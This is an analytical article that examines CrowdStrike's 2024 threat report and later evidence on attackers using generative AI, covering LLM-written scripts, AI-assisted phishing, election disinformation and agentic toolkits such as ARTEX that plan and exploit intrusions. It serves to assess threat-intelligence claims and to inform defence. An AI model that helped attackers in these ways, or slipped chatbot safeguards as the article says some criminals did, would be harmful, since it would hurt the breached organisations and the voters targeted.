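# CrowdStrike's 2024 Global Threat Report on attackers' early use of generative AI

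## What the report is and how it reaches its judgements

CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report*, released on 21 February 2024, is the tenth edition of the American security company's annual survey of computer break-ins and the groups behind them. Most of it covers 2023, with short outlooks for the year ahead. In a chapter on 2024, CrowdStrike identified generative AI (software that produces text, code, images, audio or video on request) and that year's national elections as two possible sources of disruption.

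CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. Customers install a small program, called a sensor, on their laptops and servers. The sensor records activity on the machine, blocks some of what looks malicious and sends its records to CrowdStrike. The company's Counter Adversary Operations team works from those records. CrowdStrike formed the team in 2023 by merging its intelligence analysts, who study attacking groups, with its threat hunters, who search customers' systems for intruders. The team uses "adversary" to mean an attacking group that it tracks and has named.

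### What the report covers

At the end of 2023 the team was tracking 232 adversaries, 34 of them new that year, and more than 130 clusters of malicious activity that it had not designated as named groups. In 2026 CrowdStrike's web directory, *Know your adversary*, had at least 281 profiles.

Much of the report covers stolen credentials, cloud intrusions and the speed of attacks. Attackers increasingly log in with stolen passwords instead of planting malware, and CrowdStrike reports that 75% of its detections involved no malware, up from 71% in 2022 and 40% in 2019. Intrusions into cloud systems rose by 75% in a year. "Cloud-conscious" cases, in which the intruder knows the system is a cloud service and abuses its features, rose by 110%, and one criminal group accounted for 29% of them. The main measure of speed is "breakout time", the interval between an attacker's first foothold and the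 move to a second machine. In eCrime, CrowdStrike's word for hacking done for money, the average fell from 84 minutes to 62, and the fastest case took 2 minutes and 7 seconds.

AI is a small part of the report. Generative AI takes up three of the 61 pages and the elections another three, while the list of CrowdStrike's own products and services fills five. None of the headline figures concerns AI, and none of the five closing recommendations mentions attackers' use of it.

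On the three AI pages CrowdStrike named two "opportunity areas" for attackers:

- **Computer network operations:** breaking into, moving through or damaging computer systems, including making the scripts and tools for it.
- **Social engineering and information operations:** tricking people into giving up access, money or information, and organised attempts to sway public opinion, often with false or disguised material.

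### Where the evidence comes from

Falcon's sensors supply most of the raw data. In 2023 CrowdStrike said its intelligence combined the work of analysts and threat hunters with data from incident response and "trillions" of events recorded by Falcon. In incident response, specialists called in after a break-in use logs and leftover files to reconstruct what the intruder did. The team also monitors criminal markets, and for 2023 it counted 2,992 advertisements from "access brokers", who sell ways into other people's networks, and 4,615 posts naming victims on the sites where extortion gangs publish stolen data.

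The report describes one intrusion in which an attacker guessed passwords until one worked, logged in and copied several files, including ransomware, onto the machine. When the attacker tried to run a tool for mapping the network, CrowdStrike's sensor blocked it. The attacker then opened the control panel, found out which security product was running and left without starting the ransomware. CrowdStrike's hunters alerted the customer, took the machine offline and reset the password. Evidence of this kind is very good for establishing what happened, and in what order, on a machine with a sensor.

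The report is much weaker on how common any kind of attack is. Its sample includes only detected intrusions at CrowdStrike's customers. CrowdStrike placed 61% of the hands-on intrusions it saw in North America and 1% in Africa, but it did not say where its customers are, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference reflects attackers' preferences and how much reflects where the company sells its products. The 60% rise in hands-on intrusions in a year could likewise reflect more attacks, more customers or better threat hunting, and CrowdStrike did not give the number of customers or machines needed to calculate a rate.

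Routers, firewalls and telephone systems often cannot run CrowdStrike's sensors, and the company says attackers have shifted towards such devices for that reason.

Evidence from criminal markets has a different weakness, because the criminals produce it themselves. A leak site lists only the victims that a gang chooses to name. One seller of password-stealing software claimed to have customers in two major ransomware operations, but CrowdStrike said it could not verify this. CrowdStrike's data also showed the average ransom demand falling by 27%, but the company judged the fall "highly likely" to be an outlier, because gangs and victims had become more secretive about the amounts.

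CrowdStrike dropped some of this caution when it publicised the report. In a blog post the same day, CrowdStrike (2024) described the 75% of *detections* without malware as 75% of *attacks* to gain initial access. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2024) gave 31 seconds as the time an adversary needed to drop its first tools after getting in, a figure from the single intrusion described above.

The gaps are wider still for AI use. A sensor on a victim's machine records what an attacker does there, but not whether the attacker asked a chatbot for help on a private laptop. CrowdStrike conceded that its view of AI use was "likely incomplete" and gave three possible reasons: it had few observations, machine-written material may carry no mark of its origin, and attackers may hide the evidence. Its finding that AI "was rarely observed" supporting break-ins in 2023 therefore describes only what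 its analysts could see. The true rate could be a good deal higher, and the data cannot show by how much.

### How CrowdStrike names attackers

CrowdStrike gives each group it tracks a name ending in an animal, which stands for a country or a motive. BEAR stands for Russia, PANDA for China, KITTEN for Iran and CHOLLIMA (a winged horse of Korean legend) for North Korea. Groups with these names are nation-state actors, which hack or spread propaganda for a government. SPIDER is used for eCrime groups, and JACKAL for hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

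Each name reflects an analyst's judgement that one group carried out a particular set of break-ins, and other analysts may group the break-ins differently. One example is SCATTERED SPIDER, which accounted for 29% of the cloud-conscious cases. In *Not a SIMulation*, a post about intrusions at telephone and outsourcing companies from June 2022 onwards, CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to SCATTERED SPIDER with only low confidence. Analysts at Group-IB, another security firm, see SCATTERED SPIDER as several subclusters that act separately but share tools, methods and sometimes chat forums. It is also one of the two criminal groups in CrowdStrike's AI pages, so a statement that SCATTERED SPIDER used AI may be true of only a few people under that label.

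Security firms use different names for what may be the same attackers. CrowdStrike's *Discover the adversaries targeting your industry* gives nine other names for the Iranian group IMPERIAL KITTEN, including Tortoiseshell and Crimson Sandstorm. In June 2025 CrowdStrike announced that it was working with Microsoft to align their attributions.

### Graded wording

CrowdStrike uses a few phrases to express its judgements: "likely", "highly likely" and "almost certainly". They come from government intelligence, where analysts learned early on that such words mislead unless someone defines them. The American intelligence officer Sherman Kent gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but a senior reader at the State Department had assumed something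 much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what they had meant, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent drew up a chart that matched words to percentages. His colleagues never formally adopted it, but governments now publish similar charts. The American one is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the British one is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

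| Phrase | Chart of 1964 | American standard | British standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% (as "very likely" or "highly probable") | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to just under 100% |

The charts differ slightly. Kent accepted "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", while the British standard puts it one step lower. CrowdStrike defined none of its terms in the report, so a reader can't tell which chart to use to turn its phrases into numbers. Its "likely" could mean any probability from slightly above 50% to nearly 90%.

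Levels of confidence are easy to confuse with likelihood. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* treats probability as the chance that a statement is true, and confidence as how sound the basis for that estimate is. For example, anyone can be highly confident that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads.

CrowdStrike attached such levels to some of its forecasts. It had high confidence that hacktivists would keep attacking Israeli infrastructure for as long as the war with Hamas lasted, and moderate confidence that a North Korean group would tamper with more suppliers' software. It did not define these levels either, but its other writing suggests how it uses them. CrowdStrike's *IMPERIAL KITTEN Deploys Novel Malware Families in Middle East-Focused Operations*, from November 2023, uses "low confidence" for uncorroborated claims from a single source and "moderate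 confidence" for an attribution that the analysts supported with five reasons. In an October 2025 post on the hacking of Oracle business software, CrowdStrike again gave reasons for its confidence levels without defining them. Unlike the 2024 report, that post put "moderate confidence" and "likely" in one sentence, which ODNI forbids its own analysts to do because it confuses readers.

CrowdStrike is not alone in this. The security analyst Robert M. Lee observed in *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* that most organisations use Kent's vocabulary, or something close to it, and add low, moderate and high confidence levels. Even American agencies have used these levels inconsistently, which the National Intelligence University traced to a directive that required them without defining them. But a security firm can define its levels, as Sophos, a competitor, does publicly. Its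 "high confidence" requires consistent reporting from multiple sources and few gaps or assumptions.

CrowdStrike gave no confidence levels in the three pages on generative AI. It said only that it was "difficult to confidently gauge the probability" of adversaries using such technology. That is candid, but it leaves readers to work out how much to trust each statement.

### Observation, inference and forecast

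Kent distinguished three sorts of statement, using the example of an imagined officer briefing from aerial photographs. The officer first reports what the camera has recorded, a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. He then says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, a judgement from circumstantial evidence such as the types of aircraft parked there. Finally, he predicts that the other side will "probably" extend the runways, although it may not have decided yet. CrowdStrike's AI pages contain all three sorts, often within a few lines of one another.

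An observation is something the evidence directly records. For example, logs from a break-in in February 2023 show that the criminal group INDRIK SPIDER visited ChatGPT while working in a victim's Microsoft cloud account. The visit is about as well supported as anything in the report. CrowdStrike's further claim that the group was "presumably" trying to learn how to navigate the cloud service is an interpretation.

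CrowdStrike inferred that SCATTERED SPIDER "likely" used a large language model, a generative AI that produces text and code, to write a script, because the script's layout resembled the output of such models. The analysts had no record of how the script was written. A person with tidy habits could have laid it out the same way, so the strength of the claim depends on how close the resemblance is.

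The press release blurred the distinction between observation and inference. CrowdStrike said there that it had "observed" nation-state actors experimenting with generative AI in 2023, but the only state-linked case from that year in the report's AI pages is an inference that a Chinese propaganda campaign was "likely reliant" on AI-made images.

Logs of past activity cannot settle the report's forecasts in advance. CrowdStrike expected that generative AI "will likely be used for cyber activities in 2024". This was a very safe prediction, because the company had just described such use in 2023 and one more case anywhere in the world would make it true. The report makes a bolder prediction about that year's elections, calling it "highly likely" that adversaries would use AI tools in information operations against them.

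CrowdStrike was more guarded about the barrier to entry (the skill, time and money a person needs to carry out an attack). It wrote that generative AI can "potentially" lower that barrier for less sophisticated attackers. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not give odds, and "potentially" works the same way here, since it could mean a five per cent chance or a ninety per cent one.

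## Generative AI in break-ins, and the claim about less skilled attackers

CrowdStrike rarely saw attackers use generative AI for computer network operations in 2023, though it conceded that it had probably missed some use. But it also wrote that generative AI "has massively democratized computing" for attackers and could allow less skilled people to carry out attacks. Its only evidence from actual break-ins was two cases, both involving criminal groups.

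### The two cases

In February 2023 CrowdStrike's incident responders investigated a break-in by INDRIK SPIDER, which was using another gang's ransomware. The intruders stole credentials from a store of passwords and keys in the victim's Microsoft cloud account. They visited ChatGPT, and used Google, Bing and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to look up how to get the credentials out. CrowdStrike judged that the group was probably new to cloud systems and was using generative AI "to fill these knowledge gaps".

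CrowdStrike did not report what the intruders typed into ChatGPT or what it returned. The intruders had at least four sources of help, any of which could have supplied the answer, so the theft might well have gone the same way without a chatbot.

In the other case, from the second half of 2023, SCATTERED SPIDER was already inside the login system of a North American financial company when it ran a short script to download a list of its users. CrowdStrike thought the script resembled the output of large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT. Each command had one comment (a note for human readers that the computer ignores) above it and a new line after it. CrowdStrike matched this pattern to Llama 2 70B, a model that anyone could download from Meta, and inferred that the group had "likely" used an LLM.

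### Judging a script by its layout

Many people put a comment above each command, and language models learned to write code from examples people had published. Such comments are therefore weak evidence that a model wrote a script, unless they are rare in scripts written by people.

There is some reason to think commented scripts were not rare in this group. *Worldwide Web*, by Ataide and Bojaxhi of the security firm GuidePoint, examines scripts dating to 2023 that a criminal had apparently left behind by mistake. The analysts had high confidence that this person was a current or former affiliate of SCATTERED SPIDER. A number of the scripts had comments throughout, along with step-by-step instructions, which the analysts read as a possible playbook. At least some of the material seemed to come from hacking scripts on GitHub. A neatly commented script used by a member of the group could therefore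 have come from a colleague who wrote it for others to follow, or from a stranger who posted it online.

GuidePoint's account does not rule out the use of an LLM. Ataide and Bojaxhi did not discuss AI, and a chatbot could have written some of the comments they found. The two firms may also have been looking at different people, because SCATTERED SPIDER is a loose label.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on how often people use the same layout. Suppose LLMs wrote 20 of 100 scripts and people wrote the other 80, and that 80% of the LLM scripts and 20% of the human ones have the layout. Then 16 scripts from each group have it, so finding the layout raises the probability that an LLM wrote a script from 20% to 50%.

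The layout raises the probability from 20% to 50%, which is still below the 55% at which "likely" begins in the American and British standards. Small changes in the assumptions change the probability a lot. In every case in the table, the layout appears in 80% of LLM scripts.

| Chance of LLM use before seeing the layout | Human scripts with the layout | Chance of LLM use after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
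| 20% | 5% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% |

CrowdStrike published no estimate for any of these quantities. Its finding that AI use was rare supports a low starting figure, though less strongly because CrowdStrike had limited visibility into such use. The script's match to one named model is weaker evidence than it might seem, because CrowdStrike thought the script also looked like ChatGPT's work. Its analysts may have had other reasons for saying "likely", but the reasons they published don't support that word without an assumption about how people write scripts.

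### The barrier to entry

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, wrote in the report's foreword that generative AI could "lower the barrier of entry for low-skilled adversaries" and help them launch sophisticated attacks.

CrowdStrike later explained the reasoning in *How adversaries are using GenAI for information and computer network operations*. Breaking into a network requires technical knowledge that can take years to build. Anyone with an internet connection can instruct a chatbot in ordinary language, so in theory an attacker could make and use a malicious tool without understanding how it works.

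The claim about less skilled attackers is plausible, but testing it would require evidence of people who could carry out an attack with AI but could not before, or a comparison of beginners working with and without it. Neither of the 2023 cases provides this. CrowdStrike already tracked both groups by name, and SCATTERED SPIDER was behind more of that year's cloud-conscious cases than a beginner could have carried out. CrowdStrike also had no measure of what AI added in either case, such as time saved or a step that would otherwise have failed.

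The INDRIK SPIDER case is the more useful of the two. The gang was experienced but apparently new to the cloud. If ChatGPT helped, it helped practised criminals expand into a new area, which may be just as bad for victims but is different from helping newcomers become attackers.

The report also contains evidence against the claim. Some criminals had tried to build or sell models without the safeguards that lead mainstream chatbots to refuse malicious requests. CrowdStrike found that these efforts in 2023 "frequently amounted to scams", with poor output, and that many soon disappeared. It also said the cost of training a model could deter criminals. A newcomer who tried to buy a hacking assistant that year therefore had a good chance of being scammed. The alternative was to use a public model and keep finding ways around its safeguards, which takes some skill and patience.

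CrowdStrike's forecast that attackers would use generative AI in 2024 was very safe. It did not test the claim about less skilled attackers either, since it would come true even if only experts used the technology.

### Growth in 2024 and 2025

The forecast came true almost at once, in March 2024, when criminals sent password-stealing malware with emails that an LLM had probably written. CrowdStrike called this one of its earliest "confirmed" instances of malicious LLM content, although it described the emails as only "likely" LLM-generated.

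CrowdStrike's next annual report, published in 2025, added several cases from network operations. A ransomware group called APT INC used an LLM-written script to destroy data beyond recovery. Other criminals used LLMs to build decoy websites for people searching for software. A ransomware operator in Yemen kept a public collection of tools that relied on GPT models to run commands. CrowdStrike still called attackers' use of generative AI "largely iterative and experimental" and described the lower barrier for less skilled attackers as a potential effect.

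In its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in 2025 in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". This figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, though a group may not use it in every attack. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reported the figure as a near doubling of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks", which is a different claim.

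CrowdStrike did not state its counting rule, but one example strongly suggests that it counted every attack by the groups in its chart of AI threats. The chart shows a 134% increase in incidents for the ransomware group PUNK SPIDER. Elsewhere, the report gives the same increase for *all* of PUNK SPIDER's intrusions, which reached 198 in 2025, which implies about 85 the year before. If CrowdStrike did count this way, the AI total includes all of the roughly 113 extra intrusions, even any in which AI played no part.

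AI may still have caused some of the growth. CrowdStrike found that most attackers who had taken up AI carried out more attacks than in 2024. But analysts have more chances to catch busy groups using AI, so a list of known AI users tends to include groups that were growing anyway. A fair test would compare known AI users with similar groups that did not use AI.

The speed of attacks raises a similar problem. Kurtz credited AI with shortening the time between a break-in and the damage. Average breakout time in eCrime did fall to 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling for years:

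| Year | Average breakout time | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 40% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so it cannot have caused the first drop. But the steepest drop came in 2025, when attackers were using AI far more. This is consistent with Kurtz's account but does not prove it.

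The individual cases are better evidence than the totals. PUNK SPIDER ran scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup systems, and probably used scripts generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek to destroy forensic evidence. In August 2025, an unidentified attacker added malicious code to a package that many programmers download. The code used the AI tools on each victim's machine to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to the attack at more than 90 customers.

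FANCY BEAR, a Russian state group, was less successful. Its LAMEHUG malware sent prewritten prompts to an LLM and used the replies to search a Ukrainian victim's computer. CrowdStrike found no meaningful advantage over ordinary malware and considered the campaign an experiment.

CrowdStrike judged that "moderately resourced" attackers such as PUNK SPIDER "highly likely" gained the most from generative AI. Using it well usually took technical proficiency, because the user had to notice when the output was wrong. Less sophisticated attackers could attempt things they previously could not, but they often made mistakes because they did not spot the errors.

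Criminals' own models had also advanced slightly beyond the scams of 2023. Two strains of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, shared flaws in their encryption that CrowdStrike traced to templates from WormGPT, a model tuned for cybercrime. People on the forums CrowdStrike monitored discussed WormGPT much less than ChatGPT and other mainstream models.

Kurtz's foreword again made a stronger claim than the analysis behind it. He wrote that AI had "elevated less sophisticated threat actors" and did not mention their mistakes.

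### AI agents and ARTEX

In most of the cases up to 2025, a person asked a model for a script or some text and then carried out the attack. In 2026 attackers began to hand more of the work to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. An agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the software that lets the model use tools.

Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's Counter Adversary Operations team, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that an agent run by the Chinese group VAULT PANDA issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds, while CrowdStrike's staff watched it learn. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 adversaries using agents in 30 days.

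On 21 October 2026, CrowdStrike published a report on four attackers who were using AI agents. Geller (2026) wrote in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that two of them had sophisticated harnesses and two had simple ones. The two with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such campaigns at scale was now the amount of AI processing an attacker could afford, rather than engineering.

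This is CrowdStrike's best evidence that generative AI lowers the skill barrier for attackers, since it describes real break-ins that used a basic harness. But an experienced intruder may also choose a basic one because it is enough, so the harness doesn't show that the attackers were unskilled.

By then attackers no longer had to build a harness. ARTEX, a free toolkit for testing a network's defences, appeared on GitHub in August 2026. Sabin (2026) explained how it works in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*. The user names a target and an objective, such as getting into a company's network. Agents then draw up a plan, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, sharing what they find and changing the plan when something fails. They can run around the clock with little supervision.

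ARTEX works with many language models. Its developer said in October that criminals had abused it, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took it down, but copies and modified versions continued to circulate.

CrowdStrike reported two ARTEX campaigns that month. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes how an attacker CrowdStrike could not identify stole data from financial institutions. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Sabin reported that this group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days.

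In a television interview on 2 December 2026, Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) does not define "AI-assisted". The term could cover an agent that ran a whole break-in, or a criminal who used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a phishing email.

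The figure also can't be compared with the 89% from February, because that is a growth rate for certain groups, while Kurtz gave a share of all tracked attacks. He was speaking to investors, and presented the bad news about attacks alongside strong growth in CrowdStrike's sales. Even so, "almost half" is far more than "rarely observed", and the campaigns documented that autumn leave little doubt that AI use in break-ins had grown enormously since 2023.

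### Novices or skilled groups?

Wider use of AI in attacks does not necessarily mean more attackers. If AI had brought in many new attackers, the number of break-ins should have jumped, but by the summer of 2026 it had not. CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 3 August that AI was "now embedded" across attackers' operations. Yet according to SiliconANGLE, the same threat-hunting report showed that intrusions overall had risen by only about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier. The true slowdown was probably sharper, because the new count included automated attacks that CrowdStrike had previously left out. The company attributed the slowdown to adversaries putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns, which sounds more like the work of skilled groups than of novices.

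That count came too early to capture the effect of ARTEX, which provides the strongest case that AI helps less skilled attackers. That case no longer rests only on claims from companies that sell protection. In an alert of 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that ARTEX "enables threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Cisco Talos, a security firm, likewise says in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) that such toolkits lower the skill attackers need.

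Both statements concern what the tool makes possible. Neither includes a count of novices who have used it, and most of the known users are not novices. Besides VAPOR PANDA, they include Chinese state-backed hackers whom Microsoft linked to an attack on the software company ConnectWise, and several China-linked groups that Amazon investigated. However, analysts can most easily name the groups they already know, so a capable novice would probably appear in their reports as an unknown attacker, like the one in South Korea.

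Amazon's findings suggest a gain between the two extremes. Amazon found that ARTEX let smaller groups run several campaigns at once, on a scale they could not have managed before. It also found attackers stealing access to AI models and using it to hunt for more credentials to steal. Stolen access lets them avoid the cost of processing, the obstacle CrowdStrike had identified in October.

ARTEX does not give a novice all the abilities of a skilled intruder. Its agents make many attempts and set off alarms, and John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that this could make them easier to detect. He added that it may not matter to thieves, who only need to take something valuable before anyone stops them. Meyers and Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian, told ABC News that ARTEX exploits weaknesses that hackers have used for years.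 An organisation that has fixed them is therefore better protected against both novices using ARTEX and experts working without it.

CrowdStrike still expected much of the danger from novices to come later. According to Geller, the company warned in its October 2026 report that low-skilled hackers were likely to become a lot more dangerous over the next 12 months.

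## Generative AI in deception, disinformation and the 2024 elections

Deceiving people with generative AI takes less technical skill than breaking into a network. People may still share a propaganda picture that contains a mistake, while a faulty script may not run. CrowdStrike reported three cases of AI-assisted deception from 2023 and early 2024, all of them information operations.

### The three cases

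A Chinese campaign using images that CrowdStrike called "likely" AI-made drew responses from real users on several large social media platforms in September 2023. CrowdStrike gave no example of the images, no engagement figures and no source.

Microsoft's *Digital threats from East Asia increase in breadth and effectiveness* describes first-hand what was probably the same activity. From about March 2023, suspected Chinese accounts posted pictures that looked like they came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. One showed the Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on the hand holding the torch. Extra fingers are much better evidence of AI than a neatly commented script, because people rarely make that mistake when drawing.

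Microsoft found that real users reposted these pictures more often than the visuals in earlier campaigns, but CNN (2023) noted that the company gave no specific figures. Even with the increase, engagement may have been very low, since another Chinese campaign that Microsoft described used more than 1,800 accounts and rarely got a meaningful response.

In the second case, a hacktivist group tried to use generative AI to build a spam tool that would spread pro-Azerbaijan messages. CrowdStrike did not say whether the tool worked. In June 2024 OpenAI shut down a possibly unconnected operation that used OpenAI's models to write social media comments and focused mainly on Azerbaijan and its neighbours. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) records that most of the operation's posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, though real people sometimes replied.

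In the third case, in the first weeks of 2024, Chinese actors used AI-generated content to criticise candidates in Taiwan's presidential election. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* identifies the most active group as Storm-1376, also known as Spamouflage. On election day, 13 January, the group posted fake audio of Terry Gou, a businessman who had dropped out of the race, endorsing another candidate. YouTube acted before many people heard it. The group also used AI-generated newsreaders, and memes accusing the candidate William Lai of embezzlement. The memes used mainland China's simplified characters, which Taiwan does not use.

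Microsoft had not previously seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. It put its findings under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)".

### Phishing by email and telephone

The AI pages of CrowdStrike's 2024 Global Threat Report contain no case of AI-written phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password), though this is an obvious criminal use for software that writes fluent text. The report's main example of social engineering in 2023 was SCATTERED SPIDER, whose members sent text messages and called company help desks to ask for password resets.

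Besides the malware emails of March 2024, CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) describes a fraud in which criminals used public footage of a company's chief financial officer and other staff to make deepfakes, realistic AI imitations of real people. The company transferred $25.6 million to them. Members of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group that gets its people hired as remote programmers under false names, "occasionally" used generative AI when applying for jobs. They used it to create fake LinkedIn profiles, and LLMs "likely" helped them answer interview questions. CrowdStrike responded to 304 incidents involving the group in 2024, including those in which it did not use AI.

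CrowdStrike also cited an experiment on phishing emails and got the comparison wrong. It wrote that 54% of recipients clicked on LLM-generated messages, against 12% for "likely human-written" ones. The figures come from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They divided 101 volunteers at random into four groups, each of which received a different kind of email:

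| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The 12% is therefore the rate for generic spam, and the AI emails did exactly as well as those written by human experts. CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* repeats the error, describing AI as "vastly outperforming" what it calls human-crafted phishing.

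With only about 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. The volunteers came from universities and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more likely to click than most people. The experiment also tested more than writing, because the experts sent one email to their whole group while the AI looked up each recipient and wrote to them individually.

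That difference suggests that AI's main advantage for criminals is lower cost. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large.

When CrowdStrike was preparing its 2024 report, there was experimental evidence that a skilled person still wrote better phishing emails than a model did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), GPT-generated emails had a click rate of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that people designed with a set of expert rules. AI soon caught up, and today's models are far more capable than those tested.

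Voice phishing, or "vishing", is phishing by telephone. CrowdStrike reported that its threat hunters detected 49 vishing intrusions in the first half of 2024 and 266 in the second, an increase of 442%. Monthly detections ranged from 2 in January to 93 in December.

In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) said that "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics" had fuelled the 442% increase in vishing, but the report's pages on vishing do not mention AI. They describe callers who pose as IT support, often after flooding the victim's inbox with spam, and talk the victim into opening a remote-support session. Criminals were also advertising on forums for English-speaking callers, which suggests that people were making many of the calls. A CrowdStrike blog post from the same day (2025) gives the 442% figure without crediting AI. AI may have helped some callers prepare, but CrowdStrike published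 no evidence that it drove the increase.

The percentage is also large partly because the count started low. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) reported that vishing was on track to double in 2025. If CrowdStrike counted in the same way, that means about 630 intrusions in the year, or 53 a month, well below the December 2024 level.

### How CrowdStrike ranked election threats

CrowdStrike expected national elections in 55 countries, including seven of the ten most populous. Together these countries have more than 42% of the world's population, a figure that includes children. OpenAI put the number of expected voters at over two billion.

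CrowdStrike ranked the threats to the 2024 elections by how directly they affect the vote. The most direct attack, and the least frequent, is breaking into the machines and software that record, count or transmit votes, to disrupt them or change the result unnoticed. Less direct attacks target the systems around the vote, such as registration databases and official information websites, or steal and leak the private files of candidates and parties. Hacktivists have tended to prefer simple attacks that take government websites offline or deface them.

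Disinformation is the least direct threat, but CrowdStrike judged it "almost certainly the most common" and typically the hardest to prevent. Generative AI matters most for disinformation because an attacker needs only content and a way to spread it.

CrowdStrike's example was an Iranian operation in late October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. The operators posed as a far-right American group and sent voters threatening emails telling them which candidate to vote for. They also circulated a video that supposedly showed people overseas fabricating ballots. Such disinformation about tampering can damage trust in a result even if no tampering occurs. The operation took place two years before ChatGPT's release, so it shows how much an adversary could do without today's tools.

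The ranking held up in the United States until at least two months before the 2024 vote. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) describes growing foreign attempts at influence, but one section is headed "No Efforts To Interfere in Conduct of Elections".

### The forecasts and what happened

The table sets CrowdStrike's main election forecasts against evidence published later.

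| Forecast for 2024 | CrowdStrike's grade | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries use AI tools in information operations against elections | Highly likely | Correct |
| Russia and Iran run information operations against the US and the EU | Likely | Correct for the US; good evidence of Russian activity in Europe, but not of Iranian operations against EU votes |
| China does so in its region, for example in Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan | Likely | Correct for Taiwan; unclear for the other two |
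| Russia does so in Belarus, Lithuania, Finland and Georgia | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| India and Pakistan run significant campaigns against each other's elections | Highly likely | No confirmation |
| Partisans use AI to spread disinformation within their own countries | Likely | Correct |

Some of these predictions covered countries that had already voted. According to CrowdStrike's own calendar, ten of the year's elections were over when the report came out, including those in Taiwan, Finland, Pakistan and Indonesia, which all feature in predictions about what adversaries would do. The prediction about AI had already come true in Taiwan, as CrowdStrike pointed out two sentences later.

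The American election was a fairer test of CrowdStrike's forecast. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) found that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than any other foreign actor, in text, images, audio and video. Iranian actors used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. According to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), Russia preferred Donald Trump and Iran preferred Kamala Harris, while China was not trying to influence the presidential race. These findings matched CrowdStrike's forecast, which had named Russia and Iran as the likely threats to the US and expected China to focus on places nearer its own borders.

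CrowdStrike's 2025 report described Green Cicada, a network of more than 5,000 fake accounts on X that amplified divisive issues before the 2024 US election. Other researchers had linked the network to China, and it probably ran on a Chinese-language LLM. This fits ODNI's view that China used AI to aggravate American divisions without aiming for a particular result.

The evidence is thinner elsewhere. CrowdStrike reported that Russian campaigns used generative AI against several European countries in 2024, but did not link them to particular elections. Microsoft found hundreds of Korean-language posts from Storm-1376, but these attacked Japan's 2023 release of treated nuclear wastewater and were not about South Korea's April 2024 election. CrowdStrike gave its highest grade to the forecast about Russia's neighbours, but *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg,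 2024), Meta's review of the year, does not include any of those four countries' elections among the major ones.

The only operation OpenAI reported targeting the Indian election came from a commercial company in Israel, and OpenAI disrupted it within 24 hours. A campaign between India and Pakistan may have gone unnoticed or used no AI, but "highly likely" was a strong rating for something these reviews do not confirm.

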